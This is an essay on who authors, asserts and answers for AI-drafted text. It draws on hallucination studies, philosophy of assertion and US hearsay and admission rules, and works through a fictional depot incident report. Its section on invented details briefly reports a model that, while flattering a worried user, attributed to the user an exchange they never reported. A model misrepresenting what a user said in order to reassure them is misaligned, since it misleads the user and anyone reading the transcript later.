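# Attributing authorship, belief and intent in text written with AI

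## What co-written text is and what "whose words" asks

Co-written text is text whose wording comes partly from a person and partly from a language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a passage continues. The term covers both an email with one autocompleted phrase and a ten-page report that somebody requested in a single line. Such text is now common. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, put writing help at about a quarter of all ChatGPT queries.

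Readers usually take a signed text as evidence of what the signer believes, plans or admits. That inference is weaker when the signer may not have chosen the sentence it rests on. Courts face this problem when a chatbot draft looks like a confession, platforms when they decide whose name belongs on a post, and researchers when they study people through their writing. A related literature, to which Wührl and colleagues mostly belong, is about identifying the training documents that a model's text draws on, so that their creators can get credit or payment. Attributing authorship, belief and intent instead concerns the parties to a particular text: the user who asked for it, the model that generated it and the developer that trained the model.

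### How a prompt becomes text

The prompt is what the user gives the model. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes it as usually a query or command, though it can also include background, instructions, sample answers, earlier conversation, images or audio. The output is the text the model returns, and the transcript is the saved record of both.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes a language model's basic operation as predicting which words are likely to follow a fragment of text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could add, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text until the output is complete. The paper also notes that people use "large language model" for both this bare predictor and the product built around it.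 The difference matters for attribution because a product such as ChatGPT usually adds its developer's instructions to what the user typed, so the output continues a text that the user only partly wrote.

Picking the token normally involves chance. If "brakes" has a 30% probability, it comes up about three times in ten, so two people with the same prompt get different drafts. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, but outputs can still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next one, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

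The texts had differed because a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the result slightly, which can decide between two nearly tied tokens. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts matched. In everyday use, then, a prompt does not determine the words that follow it, so reliably recovering what a user saw requires the transcript rather than running the prompt again.

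### Why outputs contain particulars nobody supplied

Every prompt leaves things out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, including some in the prompt and omitting others. Models often met the omitted requirements anyway, but inconsistently and with more risk of getting worse when the developer updated the model. Specifying everything didn't solve the problem, because very long instructions made performance worse. Missing facts are more troublesome than missing requirements, because a model can fill the gap with a hallucination, a false statement or invented source that it presents as fact.

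For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces such answers to two stages of model development.

The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Their argument compares writing with an easier task: sorting a pile that is half valid texts and half random errors. Any model can serve as a sorter, if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous texts. They then prove that

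error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ small as well. So wherever sorting is hopeless, writing must go wrong often. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. A stranger's birthday follows none, and if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of them wrong.

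Later training reduces these errors, but the usual tests encourage them by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors. More than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong.

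A work report mixes the same two kinds of material, patterns and one-off facts. Such reports usually give a cause and some account of what staff knew beforehand, and a model can learn that pattern. But what happened to this vehicle on this morning is a one-off fact that no training data could contain. The theorem covers only pretrained models, so it doesn't establish how often a finished assistant would invent details when writing up a crash, but it explains why the invented details tend to be specific and to fit their surroundings.

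Models are more likely to invent an answer when they have to fill in a form. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked how people were reacting. Any concrete answer had to be invented. GPT-5.5 invented one in only one of forty trials when it answered in prose, but in all forty when it had to fill in a template with a compulsory "sentiment" field. Ten of the thirteen models reached 100% with the template. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers. It did little for the nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which still filled in invented values in 60 to 100% of trials.

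Usman also had models fill in support tickets for phone calls that had no transcript. GPT-5.5 assigned the customer a mood in all 20 trials, but wrote "no quote available" in the field for a quotation. A model can add a disclaimer in a free-text field but not in a fixed menu. Three Claude models invented nothing about the customer, though one of them, Sonnet 4.6, had invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of its trials. Usman attributes such differences to training rather than model size, which gives developers some influence over whether a model invents details. Incident forms with a required menu of causes are similar to these templates, although Usman didn't test any.

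Sometimes the invented detail is about the user. *FIGS* (2026), a study of flattery in long conversations, includes a case in which a user was worried about a work contract. To reassure them, the model wrote "you told me" and cited an exchange between the user and a colleague that the user had never reported. Someone skimming the transcript later could easily think the user had disclosed it.

A prompt can also contain more than the user meant to put in it. Police in Heber City, Utah, tested software that drafts reports from recorded audio. According to the OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026), one draft described an officer turning into a frog because a Disney film was playing in the background. An officer quoted in the AI Incident Database remembers a very similar report and blames a Harry Potter film. He said that until he reached the part about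 the frog, he had been thinking that it "really looks like an officer wrote it".

Nobody will blame the officer for the frog, but Calder and colleagues, who studied policing in England and Wales, worry about additions that are easier to believe. A detail that a model adds to a witness statement could make a weak case look stronger and lead prosecutors to charge someone they otherwise wouldn't have. If the defence spots the addition, the witness could lose credibility and a sound case could collapse.

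### From autocomplete to agents

Co-writing comes in degrees. *AnchoredAI* (2025) places Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests a phrase at a time to save typing, at the light end. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) defines a scale from G0 to G5. G0 is text written without generative AI, and G1 is autocomplete. G2 and G3 are drafts from a simple and a detailed prompt, G4 is text that emerges from a conversation, and G5 is the product of a structured, multi-step pipeline. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses only four categories, chosen so that software can try to tell them apart: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully generated.

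Students interviewed for *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) described the range by the system's role, from corrector through polisher, composer and advisor to deliberator, which works out what to say as well as how to say it. At some point in that range, the paper observes, the writer stops writing text for the system to review and starts reviewing text the system wrote. The students checked whether the message avoided looking like AI and whether it sounded like them, so a false sentence in the right tone would pass their review.

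All of these scales grade how a text was produced, but they don't record how it was used. A draft written from a detailed prompt is level G3 whether it stays in a folder or goes to a thousand customers. This omission matters more with AI agents, which are models that take actions, such as sending messages, without a person approving each one, because there may be no reviewer.

### Four questions in one

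"Whose words are these?" combines four questions. Composition concerns who chose the exact words. Assertion concerns who presents the sentence as true and commits to its truth, though philosophers disagree about what that commitment requires. Intent concerns whose purpose the text serves and what effect that person wanted it to have. Answerability concerns who must justify the statement, correct it or bear the consequences if it is wrong.

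The four questions can have different answers even without AI, as they do in ghostwriting, which nobody finds paradoxical. Suppose a freelance ghostwriter composes a letter telling a mining company's shareholders that "our dams are sound". The company's chair reads and signs the letter, and so asserts what it says. The finance director commissioned it to hold up the share price before a sale that the chair knows nothing about, so that aim is the finance director's. If a dam fails, the shareholders will seek their money from the company.

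When a model replaces the ghostwriter, it becomes harder to find out where a sentence came from. A lawyer can ask the freelancer about the source of the sentence about the dams, and the freelancer may remember a phone call. If the lawyer asks a model, the answer is also generated text and could be invented in the same way as the original sentence.

The sociologist Erving Goffman had already drawn a similar distinction in *Forms of Talk* (1981), which divides the speaker into three roles. The animator is the body or device that produces the utterance, the "sounding box". The author chose the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, whose beliefs they express, and "who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. Goffman's exceptions include the simultaneous translation of a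 speech that its original speaker is committed to but did not write.

Goffman's author corresponds to composition, but his author chooses both the sentiment and the wording. With a prompt, the user can supply the sentiment, such as a complaint, while the model supplies the sentences. His principal covers assertion and part of answerability, and it combines belief with commitment. Gill (2023), in *Footing*, keeps only belief, defining the principal as the one whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the utterance expresses. For most speech the two definitions pick out the same person. They can differ for someone who signs a page without reading it, who may well be committed to a sentence that expresses no belief they hold. The animator matches none of the four questions; its nearest equivalent in writing is whatever transmits the text, such as a mail program or an agent. Goffman has no separate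 role for the person who wanted the effect, such as the finance director in the share price example.

He also notes that listeners commonly hear a bare statement as the present belief or intention of whoever voices it, which is roughly how a recipient reads an email from a named sender. He adds that a principal speaks in some social capacity, often as a "we" larger than the individual. When a model writes "we" in a business letter, it sets the capacity in which its user speaks as well as the wording.

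### A running example

In a fictional case, a manager at a delivery depot uses a short prompt to ask an AI for an incident report for head office. The manager writes that a van hit the gate that morning, that the driver says he braked but it didn't stop in time, and that nobody was hurt. The output is a tidy page in the manager's name, and its third paragraph contains the sentence "we knew the brakes were worn". The prompt didn't mention worn brakes or anyone knowing about them. The example leaves open whether the brakes were worn and whether the manager knew.

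It has four variants:

- The manager never sends the draft. It survives only in the transcript.
- The manager reads the draft through, leaves the sentence in and sends the report.
- The manager sends the report without reading it.
- The manager has given the job to an AI agent with access to the depot's mailbox. The agent generates the report and emails it to head office before any person has seen it.

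If the crash leads to a lawsuit, four legal terms will matter. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current hearing and offered to prove that it is true. The declarant is the person who made the statement. A party admission is a party's own statement, or one the law attributes to them, offered against them. Adoption means taking another's words as one's own by signing, sending, repeating or acting on them.

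Adoption has a counterpart outside the law. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, treats a model's outputs as proposals that guide action only when a person takes them up. The manager's pressing "send" might count as taking the sentence up, whether or not the manager has read it. If the agent sends the report instead, only the manager's earlier decision to give the agent the job could count, and the manager made that decision before the sentence about the brakes existed.

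## Philosophical accounts of who asserts a drafted sentence

Philosophers have explained assertion mainly through the speaker's belief, the speaker's intention towards an audience, or the commitment the speaker takes on. In ordinary talk, a speaker rarely has one of these without the others, but this can happen when a person sends a sentence that a model composed. Whether a manager who sends a model-drafted incident report unread has asserted its sentence "we knew the brakes were worn" therefore depends on which of the three assertion requires.

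### What asserting requires

On some early accounts, people could assert only what they believed. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call this too strong, because insincere speakers assert things they don't believe. A weaker version avoids this objection by requiring only that the speaker be capable of believing or disbelieving the sentence and present it as something they believe. A manager who reads the report and leaves the sentence in meets this condition, even if privately sure that the brakes were fine. A manager who never reads the report has no attitude to the sentence. Sending it may be careless, but it isn't lying, and it is hard to see how it expresses a belief. One could reply that anyone who signs a report presents themselves as believing all of it. But that reply relies on what signing means rather than on what the manager thinks, which brings it close to the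 commitment account.

Who asserts a sentence is a separate question from what the sentence is evidence of. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy. He argues that if an expert generated the text, that is some evidence that the view is worth thinking about, and more than if a model generated it. Similar reasoning applies to the sentence about the brakes. If the manager had typed it, head office could reasonably suspect that the manager knew something, since people have little reason to bring up worn brakes otherwise. If a model supplied it, that inference is much weaker, whoever counts as having asserted the sentence.

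Paul Grice's 1957 account is based on the effect the speaker intends to have on the audience. As Williams and Bayne set it out, the speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to believe partly because of that recognition. The manager who sends the report unread surely intends head office to believe it. Whether this intention covers the third paragraph depends on whether people can intend others to believe a sentence they don't know they are sending. A sender could intend the reader to believe whatever is on the page, but few people who send an unread page would describe their purpose that way. They want the reader to believe the account they asked for.

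Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives an alternative that makes the gap easier to see. Ludwig objects that Grice's conditions still let a speaker deceive the hearer about the speaker's own intentions, and he treats assertion as something speaker and hearer do together. The speaker acts only if a certain condition holds, and the hearer, who knows this, learns from the act that it does. The sexton of a Boston church put one lantern in the belfry to tell Paul Revere that the British were coming by land. The signal worked because the number of lanterns depended on the route. A manager who didn't read the report would have sent it with or without the sentence about the brakes, so whether that sentence reached head office didn't depend on anything the manager knew about the brakes.

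The commitment account does not depend on any of this psychology. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, distinguishes two versions. The liability version, associated with Charles Sanders Peirce, holds that a speaker accepts a penalty if the sentence turns out to be false, as a witness does under oath. The dialectical version, associated with Robert Brandom, holds that a speaker takes on a duty to give reasons when somebody challenges the claim. Shapiro finds the dialectical version more defensible. On either version, head office can ask how long the manager had known, and the manager owes an answer whether or not they read paragraph three.

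Asserting something takes more than being committed to it, though. A manager who reports that all six vans failed inspection is committed to the third van having failed, but hasn't asserted that it did. One solution is to also require that the speaker openly present that very sentence as true. People who send a report in their own name seem to do this even for the sentences they didn't read.

The draft that never leaves the transcript is easier to judge, because the manager hasn't presented it to anyone. Ludwig allows that people can assert things in a secret diary, and a prompt may sometimes resemble a diary entry. But the sentence about the brakes is in the output, which the manager requested and then left alone.

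### Spokespersons and ghostwriters

People often assert things in words that others chose. Ludwig calls this proxy assertion, in which a principal asserts something through a proxy, such as a spokesperson. The principal has to authorise the spokesperson, and the audience has to understand what a spokesperson does and know that this one is authorised. The spokesperson's words then commit the principal as if the principal had spoken, even if the principal is asleep or dead at the time. The spokesperson doesn't have to believe what they say. For example, if President Nixon's spokesman passed on a denial that the spokesman privately thought was false, any lie was Nixon's.

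A principal is less closely tied to the exact words when the spokesperson chooses them, a case Ludwig compares to ghostwriting. The principal can't have intended sentences that nobody had yet thought of, so Ludwig attributes to the principal what they meant to convey and whatever follows straightforwardly from it. In 2015 Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department, answered a question about defeating ISIS with "I think there's a few stages here". A reporter could fairly write that the Obama administration claimed to have a plan in stages, but no reporter would write that it had made a claim about what Harf thinks.

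The principal may disavow any detail more specific than they intended, and anything that goes beyond the authority they gave the spokesperson. Ludwig's example is the White House press secretary Sean Spicer, who said in 2017 that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons". Nobody took the Trump administration to have committed itself to that claim.

By this test the manager could disavow "We knew the brakes were worn", because it adds a damaging fact that doesn't follow from the prompt, whereas "The vehicle collided with the gate" rephrases what the prompt contained. But head office didn't know that anything other than the manager had chosen the email's words, so it couldn't discount them as a reporter discounts a press secretary's improvisations. Similarly, a company chair who signs a ghostwritten letter can't easily plead afterwards that the ghostwriter went too far. The latitude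 that Ludwig gives principals makes most sense where the audience knows there is a proxy.

Ludwig also allows a principal to endorse words after the fact. He suggests that in many settings silence is enough, provided the principal clearly knows what the proxy said and has had a chance to object. On this view, the decisive moment for the unread report is when the manager finds out about the sentence, perhaps when head office writes back, rather than when the report is sent.

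### Whether a model can speak for someone

Ludwig's proxies are people, who mean something by their words. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, extended the idea to machines at a time when route planners were among the best examples. He coined the term "speech actant" for anything, human or not, that originates a message instead of relaying one, and he set five conditions:

- The message's content and force come from the entity's own inferences and use of language.
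- The entity delivers the message actively.
- It is usually sensitive to what makes an utterance good in its context, such as relevance.
- When it presents something as true, it usually responds to evidence, to its other representations and to the truth.
- The message could in principle be insincere.

The last condition is a reply to Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine whose inner state leads directly to its printout can break down but can't lie. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a navigation system to send drivers past its shops. The directions then depart from the truth by design, although the motive is human.

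A thermometer isn't a speech actant, because it infers nothing. Programs that translate or summarise aren't speech actants either, since they pass on somebody else's message. The Google software that gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk is a much stronger candidate, because no human being may ever have considered step 110 before the software produced it. A model that tidies up the manager's notes is close to Nickel's summariser, but it stops being one when it writes the sentence about the brakes.

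Nickel then divides the author's role. The machine supplies the content of an utterance, while the utterance's force (its being a claim or a promise) comes from whoever deployed the machine. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the purchase, although she chose the brand. Nickel concedes that without some such rule, perhaps nobody is responsible. He foresaw an airline ticket seller disowning deals its system had made, claiming that they didn't reflect the company's intentions. He expected legal and institutional norms to partly settle when a computer speaks and for whom.

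Williams and Bayne have two objections to treating chatbots as proxies. The first is that someone who asks a chatbot a general question can't identify a principal behind the answer. This matters little for co-written text, where the sender is an obvious candidate. The second, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025), is harder to answer. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on the principal's words, but one with freedom to interpret makes her own assertions about what the principal thinks, and needs a mind to do so. The sentence about the brakes fits neither case, because the manager wrote no such script and it is doubtful that the model held any view about what the manager knew. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also challenges the proxy solution, and concludes that either these machines don't speak at all or philosophers must broaden the notion of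 responsibility.

If a sender has read the draft, we don't need the proxy theory to explain how they assert what it says. People who send condolence cards with printed verses are using words they found, and the card company isn't acting as their spokesman. It is only unclear who asserts the words when the sender never saw them.

### Whether the model itself asserts anything

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, think that Nickel's insincerity condition excludes too much. An airport gate announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. They propose the term "quasi-testimony" for a machine's linguistic output that its makers designed to resemble human testimony and to conform to a similar norm of accuracy. They add "quasi" because machines differ from people. Two of the differences they listed, that machines couldn't be playful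 or cope outside the contexts they had been programmed for, no longer hold for current chatbots. They also noted that machines make mistakes no human would, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol, and that machines lack moral worth.

Butlin and Viebahn give a stricter account, in which an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world and must be open to sanction by others. Training a model for correctness may give its outputs that function. But a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and they see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints, where the complaints improve the readings but do not punish the thermometer.

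Williams and Bayne classify what chatbots produce as proto-assertion, a category between asserting and not asserting. Chatbots can defend, explain and retract a claim, which makes them more like speakers than a thermometer is. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day, and who is on the way to asserting something. They quote two opponents, Green and Michel, who doubt that anything can be partly a speech act. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili defends a pluralist view, on which artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. That would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't.

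Even if the most generous of these positions is right, the model doesn't assert the sentence about the brakes. The "we" in the report refers to the depot. If the model asserts anything in that exchange, it is something like "here is your report", and the report is a draft of what somebody else might say. Even a human assistant with all the beliefs and interests that assertion might require wouldn't assert that the depot knew about the brakes by typing it into a draft for the boss.

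### Whether the sentence could be the model's own belief

The sentence would show what the model "believed" had happened only if the model had an internal state that represented the brakes as worn and produced the sentence. That state would also have to respond to evidence and fit with the model's other representations.

Some evidence suggests that models have states of roughly this kind. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found patterns in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The patterns therefore functioned in some ways like beliefs. Other researchers urge caution about such findings, and Williams and Bayne doubt that chatbots have full beliefs. Bernard Williams would also have wanted more than belief-like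 states, since he tied assertion to deciding whether to say what one believes.

One can grant that a model has a belief about the capital of Chad, which its training data mention many times, and still deny that it has one about this van's brakes. Neither the training data nor the prompt contained any information about their condition, so a belief would have had almost no evidence to respond to. One could check by requesting the report fifty times with the same prompt. If six drafts mention worn brakes and the rest leave the brakes out, the sentence is due more to chance than to any settled view. Even if all fifty mentioned worn brakes, that might only reflect what such reports usually contain.

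### Reading without an author's intention

Head office still has to interpret the sentence. Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, has long dealt with texts whose authors can't be consulted, and Razeghi surveys recent attempts to apply it to language models. Friedrich Schleiermacher distinguished grammatical interpretation, which works from a text's language and genre, from psychological interpretation, which reconstructs the author's thinking. Grammatical interpretation works well on the incident report, but psychological interpretation goes wrong because it reconstructs the manager's thinking from words the manager didn't think of.

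Paul Ricœur held that writing frees a text from its author's intention and original situation, so it can mean more than the author had in mind. Razeghi finds this especially relevant to AI text, where no single human intention governs the words. Maciag, another scholar in the survey, is less comfortable, arguing that artificial text changes or even excludes the context readers traditionally rely on. Razeghi describes such text as "orphaned".

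This helps explain what the sentence means, which is plainly that people at the depot knew, but not who asserts it. Ricœur's idea of appropriation, in which a reader takes up what a text discloses, comes closer to answering that. Razeghi applies it to the person using the model, who is normally the first to read the output, and glosses it as "interpretation and use". A manager who sends the report unread has used it without interpreting it, so hasn't appropriated it in this sense. Razeghi wants people to keep responsibility for such texts, but the unread report shows that responsibility can't rest on appropriation alone.

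### Credit and blame

People can be answerable for a sentence they never asserted, as an employer can be for a clerk's mistake. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the "assertions" of machines can justify a reader's belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On this view, if nobody accepts responsibility for the sentence about the brakes, head office shouldn't discipline anyone on the basis of it.

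Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that responsibility for AI-assisted text is lopsided. Their case comes down to four premises:

- Credit for a good text depends on the skill and effort that the person put into it.
- A model that writes the text takes over much of that skill and effort.
- Blame for a bad text needs less. It is enough that the person was reckless or didn't check.
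- Using a model doesn't remove the person's ability to check.

So the user may deserve less credit for good text and still deserve full blame for bad text.

One objection is that credit and blame should go together, so if a brilliant paragraph isn't really the user's, neither is a libellous one. The premises allow the reply that the credit is for composing and the blame is for releasing. This reply works, but it narrows the conclusion, because credit and blame still largely go together within each act. The manager deserves little credit for composing the model's elegant paragraphs and equally little blame for inventing the worn brakes. The manager does deserve blame for releasing the report without reading it, just as a colleague who reads the draft and deletes the sentence deserves some credit. A small asymmetry remains, as it did when the mistakes were a typist's, because checking one's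 own report is a duty, and people are blamed more for neglecting a duty than praised for doing it.

"Full" blame is also too strong, because a manager who invented the worn brakes to get a mechanic sacked would have done something worse than one who skipped paragraph three. Careful reading doesn't catch every fault either. Stunlaw's *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) discusses a scenario from a paper by Earp and colleagues, in which a researcher gives a model fragments of an argument and gets back a paragraph that closely mirrors "Smith (1975)". The researcher could read every word and not notice the resemblance. Any blame depends on whether they should have searched the literature, which one can expect of a scholar but hardly of a depot manager.

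The premises about credit fit some users better than others. Stunlaw objects that Earp and colleagues ignore the difference between automating a task and augmenting the person who does it. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares the user of a model to the senior author of a scientific paper, who may direct the work and vouch for it without drafting the text. Such a user could earn real credit for the direction, though not for the prose. The manager, who wrote a short prompt, earns very little credit for either. These are claims about what people deserve, and surveys of how people assign credit and blame can't settle them.

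### What each account requires for adoption

The accounts differ over what adopting a sentence requires, but each difference depends on facts that a court could hear evidence about. A manager who reads the sentence and sends it has adopted it under almost any account, while no account treats a draft left in the transcript as adopted. Whether adoption is enough also depends on what it is supposed to prove. Under the commitment account, a manager can be answerable for an unread sentence, but that is no reason to think that anyone at the depot knew about the brakes.

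| Account | The sentence becomes the manager's when | Facts to establish | If sent unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | the manager presents it as something they believe | whether the manager knew what it said | not adopted |
| Intention | the manager means head office to believe it and to recognise that aim | what the manager was trying to get across | adopted only if a blanket intention is enough |
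| Commitment | the manager openly puts it forward as true and so has to defend it | whether the manager sent the report in their own name | adopted |
| Proxy assertion (Ludwig) | it falls within what the manager authorised and head office knows about the proxy, or the manager endorses it later | the prompt, what head office knew, and what the manager did on learning of the sentence | not adopted until the manager learns of it and lets it stand |
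| Machine proxy (Nickel) | a law or convention makes the system speak for the manager | who deployed the system, and under what rule | depends on the rule |
| Appropriation (Razeghi) | the manager interprets it and uses it | whether the manager read the draft before sending it | not adopted |

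## How hearsay and admission rules apply to a mixed transcript

Before a jury can read "we knew the brakes were worn", a judge has to decide whether the rules of evidence admit it, and for what purpose. US federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) prints them as they stood in December 2024. Suppose the landlord who owns the depot's gate sues both the delivery company and the manager, claiming that they sent out a van they knew was unsafe. The landlord's lawyers have the transcript and whatever the manager sent to head office, and want to use the sentence to prove what people at the depot knew.

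### Whether an output is a statement

Hearsay is generally inadmissible, but only a statement can be hearsay. Rule 801(a) defines a statement as a person's assertion, whether spoken, written or made through conduct, and Rule 801(b) defines the declarant as the person who made it. According to the Haub Advocacy Blog, from Pace University's law school, breathalyser readings, GPS data and alarm logs fall outside the rule because no person made them. A chatbot isn't a person, so on the ordinary reading its output alone is not a statement.

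At least one federal court, in Tennessee, has applied this reasoning to an AI product. In Malia v. State Farm (2025), which *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* discusses, an insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, radar data and AI. The policyholder called the report hearsay. The court disagreed because the federal appeals courts broadly agree that machine-generated data isn't a statement, and it cited a 2021 decision about fax logs. But a fax log records an event, and the wind report at least drew on measurements. When a model writes about brakes without any information on them, its output is based on neither. The wording of the rule is therefore a better reason to treat that output the same way than its similarity to the evidence in these cases.

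Oddly, the less a human contributes to an output, the more easily it escapes the hearsay rule under this exemption. *AI-generated evidence in California courts* (Cole, 2026) points out the same effect in California's similar rule. If an outside mechanic had written to the landlord that the van's brakes were worn, the letter would need an exception to the hearsay rule, but the same words from a chatbot wouldn't. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) covers an article by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who warns that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

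The exemption probably doesn't cover everything a model writes. *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* predicts that courts will still treat text as a person's statement if that person supplied the facts and the model only reworded them. Otherwise anyone could get around the hearsay rule by pasting a statement into a chatbot. On this view, a judge has to compare each sentence of the incident report with the prompt. "A van struck the depot gate this morning" is the manager's statement in different words. The model added "We knew the brakes were worn", so that sentence is nobody's statement, at least while it stays in the draft.

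A sentence that is nobody's statement can't be hearsay, which removes an obstacle for the landlord. The landlord still has to show relevance. Rule 401 requires evidence to make some fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and a guess by a model with no information about this van barely does. The landlord could fairly reply that the manager had mentioned the brakes in an earlier conversation and that the chatbot had stored the detail, but then the landlord should produce the earlier message, which would be the manager's own statement.

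### How words count against a party

Rule 801(d)(2) takes certain statements out of the hearsay rule when an opponent offers them against a party. The text of *Rule 801* gives five routes:

- (A) The party made the statement.
- (B) The party "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true" what the statement says.
- (C) A person whom the party authorised to speak on the subject made it.
- (D) The party's agent or employee made it, on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while the relationship lasted.
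- (E) The party's co-conspirator made it, during and in furtherance of the conspiracy.

The landlord doesn't have to show that whoever made the statement had firsthand knowledge, as the committee that drafted the rule explained in its original note. So the manager can't keep the sentence out by proving that they never looked at the brakes.

A drafting tool doesn't fit any of these routes by itself. Route (C) requires a person, so the model isn't an authorised spokesperson, however clearly the manager asked it to write on their behalf. (It may be less clear whether "agent" in (D) covers AI agents that send messages themselves.) The output can therefore count against the manager only through something the manager did, and against the company only through something the manager or another employee did.

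The rule also requires a judge to consider the statement, but the statement alone can't establish that the speaker was authorised or worked for the company. If the model heads its draft "Authorised report of the depot manager", the landlord still needs other evidence of the manager's job. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that judges decide such preliminary points on the balance of probabilities and aren't bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege, when they do. So a judge can read the whole transcript before deciding whether the manager adopted any of it.

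### The incident report, unsent, read and unread

The prompt is the manager's own statement, even if the manager never sends the draft. The landlord can use it against the manager under (A), and against the company under (D), because reporting crashes is part of the manager's job. The manager also typed in the prompt that the driver said he had braked. The company can't keep the driver's words out as hearsay, because he was an employee describing his own work. The manager probably can, because the driver works for the company and not for the manager.

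The unsent output is much harder to use, because the manager did nothing to adopt it. The drafters' note accepts silence as adoption where a person would have protested if the statement were untrue. Someone whose colleague says over lunch "you knew those brakes were worn" might well protest. But there is no point in denying something to a chatbot, and people abandon drafts for many reasons, including that the draft is wrong. The landlord would have a better case if the manager had corrected the time of the crash in paragraph two and the driver's name in paragraph four, but left paragraph three unchanged.

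A manager who reads the report and sends it has either made the statement or adopted it, and it hardly matters which. The statement can also be used against the company under (D). The company can't object that the report was internal, because under the drafters' note a party's own books and records can be used against it even if they weren't meant for outsiders. Both defendants can still tell the jury that the sentence is false, since an admission isn't conclusive. The manager can add that "we" might have meant the depot's mechanics. This helps the company less, because its mechanics' knowledge of its vans would probably count as its own.

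If the manager sends the report unread, the manager's lawyer could argue that the manager never asserted the sentence about the brakes. Under the drafters' note, nothing is an assertion unless somebody intended it as one, and the manager intended to assert an account of a crash without knowing that it contained a claim about brakes. The landlord would answer that "manifested" in (B) refers to outward signs, and that a report in the manager's name looked to head office like the manager's report. It is unclear who would win, since "adopted" may imply knowing what one adopts.

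The hearsay rule, however, doesn't exclude the sentence in either case. If the manager asserted it, it is a party's own statement, and if nobody asserted it, it isn't a statement under the rule. The manager's lawyer would do better to argue that an unread sentence is weak evidence of what the manager knew.

How the manager responds to head office could be better evidence than the report. If head office writes back to ask how long the depot had known, and the manager answers "about a week", the landlord no longer needs the model's sentence. If the manager reads the question and doesn't answer for a month, the silence is much stronger evidence than an abandoned chat, because most employees would quickly correct a mistake like that.

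The incentives change if the landlord sues somebody else, such as an independent garage that serviced the van. The manager isn't a party to that case or an employee of the garage, so Rule 801(d)(2) doesn't help the landlord. The garage now benefits if the manager asserted the sentence, because that would make it hearsay. The landlord could call the manager as a witness and produce the report if the manager denied that anyone had known. Under the text in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, an earlier inconsistent statement counts as proof only if the witness gave it under penalty of perjury in a proceeding or deposition, and no incident report meets that test. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recorded that an amendment admitting the inconsistent statements of all testifying witnesses was due to take effect on December 1, 2026. The amendment would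 remove much of the garage's advantage.

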